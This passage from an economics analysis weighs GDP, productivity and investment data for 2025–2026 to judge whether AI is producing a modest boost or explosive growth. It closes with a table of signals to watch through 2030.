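Quarterly data hardly help, since they divide the same years into smaller and noisier pieces. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly GDP growth since late 2020. One quarter of 10 percent annualised growth would fall outside the model's 99 percent range, but a quarter of 5 percent would not. A 10 percent quarter would be a reasonable first alarm, but the model uses only about five years of data. Growth also reached about 16 percent in the second quarter of 1978, after a harsh winter, and did not stay high.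 A full year is a better test. Income per person has not grown by more than about 6.5 percent in any year since 1950, and it last grew by 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, during wartime mobilisation.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the BEA. An annual rate shows how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1 percent in the third quarter. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average annual rate since 1947 as 3.1 percent.

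Quarterly growth rates vary widely. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew by about 2.2 percent. Subtracting population growth of 0.3 percent leaves about 1.9 percent per person, close to the historical trend of 2 percent.

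The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm business rose by 2.1 percent over the same year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It raised the estimate to 2.4 percent on 8 December, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is 0.8 points above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The current cycle also began three years before ChatGPT came out. So the data fit a return to normal growth at least as well as they fit an AI boom.

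Revisions add to the uncertainty. Statisticians publish a first estimate about a month after the quarter ends, before all the surveys and company records have arrived. BEA first put third-quarter GDP growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it by 0.9 points, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than first estimated. This raised productivity growth for the quarter from 3.6 to 4.9 percent. The yearly figure was revised by 0.3 points, as much as the whole boost on the Dallas chart.

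The estimates of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 are even more confusing. The January 2026 edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported growth at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, but only 1.9 percent over the year. BLS later raised the quarterly rate to 5.2 percent, in a release that also cut its estimates of hours worked from spring 2024 onwards. But its December release describes the latest figure of 4.9 percent as the highest since 2020, so BLS must have lowered the 2025 figure before then.

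Revisions sometimes uncover a real change. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment*, recalls that productivity figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of a computer boom, but later revisions showed that growth had begun to speed up before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had distrusted the official figures because they didn't fit the surge in technology investment and what executives told him. Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, wants policymakers to look for similar clues now.

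### What data centres add to growth

A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if no one later finds a profitable use for it. A boom in AI investment can therefore raise growth on the trend path as well as on the explosive one. The boom adds directly to growth only while spending is rising, so if companies spend the same amount next year as this year, its direct contribution to next year's growth is zero.

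Imports further reduce AI spending's contribution to growth, because most of the servers and chips come from abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), combines spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then adjusts for trade. It estimates that AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That estimate already subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts.

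In the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software at 9.6 percent, according to first estimates in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Yet computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as was subtracted for imported computers and chips, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic. But Rainey also reports that data centres displaced home building, and residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent.

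Headline estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely because they cover different periods and kinds of spending. The ING economist Knightley attributes about half of the growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, before subtracting imports. For 2025, Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* cites estimates of 92 percent for the first half, 39 percent for the third quarter and, from Goldman's Jan Hatzius, "basically zero" for the whole year. Shares of growth also become almost meaningless when growth is close to zero, as in late 2025.

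Investment is better evidence of what companies believe than of what AI has achieved. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, Jessica and Jonathan Wachter expect the largest technology firms' capital spending to rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $1.09 trillion in 2027. They calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise 170 percent to justify these firms' plans, which would leave GDP about 5 percentage points higher by 2030. A version with further AI breakthroughs in 2029 and 2030 gives 58 points. The calculation assumes that the firms are right, so it overstates the gain if they are overbuilding or spending mainly to keep rivals out.

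### Why productivity gains may come late

Electricity is the usual example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry worked out how to generate a current around the 1830s, and Thomas Edison sold electric lighting from 1879, but Daly links electricity to the strong productivity growth of 1920 to 1940. Early factories often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners lay out the factory around the flow of work.

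Daly thinks many uses of AI are still at the first stage. A bank that uses AI to check loan documents saves time, but the loan process stays the same.

The comparison suggests different dates depending on where the count starts. Counting a century from the first research on neural networks, in the 1940s and 1950s, suggests productivity gains around the middle of this century. If the count instead starts at ChatGPT and runs 40 years, the time from Edison's lighting to the 1920s, it suggests the early 2060s. Daly stresses that AI is already well along its path.

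A second cause of delay is the uncounted investment that firms make when they reorganise around new software. Economists call the resulting dip and climb in measured productivity the J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers produces 100 units of output, then moves five workers to redesigning its processes around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. Later the five return to their old jobs and the new processes raise everyone's productivity by 10 percent, which brings output to 110. Measured productivity has risen by 16 percent from its low point, although the true gain is 10 percent.

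For the whole economy, let u be the share of true output that goes into such uncounted investment. Then, approximately,

measured growth = true growth − yearly rise in u

If u is constant, no growth goes unmeasured. For one extra point of growth to go unmeasured for five years, u would have to rise by 5 percentage points, or about $1.5 trillion a year in today's economy. That is around twice what the big technology firms are spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. Such a rise would be difficult, but firms might manage it because the main cost is staff time spread over the whole economy. Hiding 13 extra points in the same way would soon absorb most of the economy's output. The J-curve can therefore explain why a modest boost is missing from the data, but it is a poor explanation for the absence of explosive growth.

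*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) takes AI's potential seriously but argues that the speed of human and organisational change limits its effects more than progress in capability does. Narayanan points to software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but release it only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He expects other cognitive jobs to follow this pattern, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the vaguer work in between.

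AI could spread faster than electricity did because it reaches users through devices and networks they already have, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of workers used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start. The Windfall Trust brief cites a study in which start-ups built this way had 25 percent fewer staff.

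The strongest reason is that AI might do the reorganising. A sufficiently capable AI could plan new processes, write the software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, perhaps compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is more convincing for the AI that firms use today than for AI that could run a competing firm by itself.

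### Earlier signals

GDP data alone will do little by 2030 to distinguish a faster growth path from the 2 percent trend. On the ramp that starts in 2027 and ends at 18 percent, growth per person averages 4 percent from 2027 to 2030. If actual growth also averages 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points a year, the data would be about five times as likely under the ramp as under the trend. Someone who began with odds of 15 to 1 against the ramp would still think the trend about three times as likely as the ramp.

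Soto and colleagues look for evidence earlier in the causal chain, from AI's capabilities and costs to investment and adoption, and then to productivity and jobs. They sort industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as information and finance, than in industries such as construction and hospitality, but the trends have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap would be early evidence of a boost from AI, although productivity in exposed industries may have been growing faster for other reasons. Adoption figures also need care, because surveys suggest that many firms that report using AI use it very little.

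The speed of AI research is the most direct signal of a feedback loop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

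The next table shows what each path implies for 2030. The growth rates follow from the paths, assuming the fast weak-links simulation starts in 2026. The other rows are rough judgements about what each path would require.

| Signal in 2030 | Trend | Boost | Acceleration with weak links | Explosive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of GDP per person | About 2% | 2.2–3.4% | 2.1% (slow) to 5% (fast) | 5% and rising on the ramp; about 15% or more on steeper paths |
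| AI investment | Falls as a share of GDP | Levels off as a share of GDP | Grows somewhat faster than GDP | Takes a rapidly growing share of GDP |
| Share of work that AI affects (1.4% in mid-2026) | Under 4% | 4–12% | Over 12%, mostly cognitive | Over 30%, with robots spreading quickly |
| Speed of AI progress (pace before the recent acceleration = 1) | About 1 | 1–2 | 2 or more, then steady | Several times faster and still rising |
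| Productivity in exposed industries | Usual lead over other industries | Lead widens for some years | Lead keeps widening | Other industries start to speed up too |
| Output of nearly automated industries | Modest rise | Clear rise, with lower prices | Huge rise, but a shrinking share of spending | Huge rise, with a stable or growing share of spending |

No single row is enough to identify the path. An investment bust in 2028 would fit the trend path, but it could also mean that firms had built too much too early. AI research could keep speeding up while construction and health care stayed slow, as the weak-links model implies. The fast weak-links path and the explosive ramp both have growth of about 5 percent in 2030, so telling them apart depends on the last two rows.

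Software is the first industry where this test is possible. If AI writes almost all the code and output still rises only moderately, as Narayanan reports, people are holding back production even in the industry that AI has automated most. If output soars and its price collapses, software will matter less and less to total growth. An explosive path also requires cheap software to speed up the industries that make physical things, which would show up in productivity in construction, transport and manufacturing. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.
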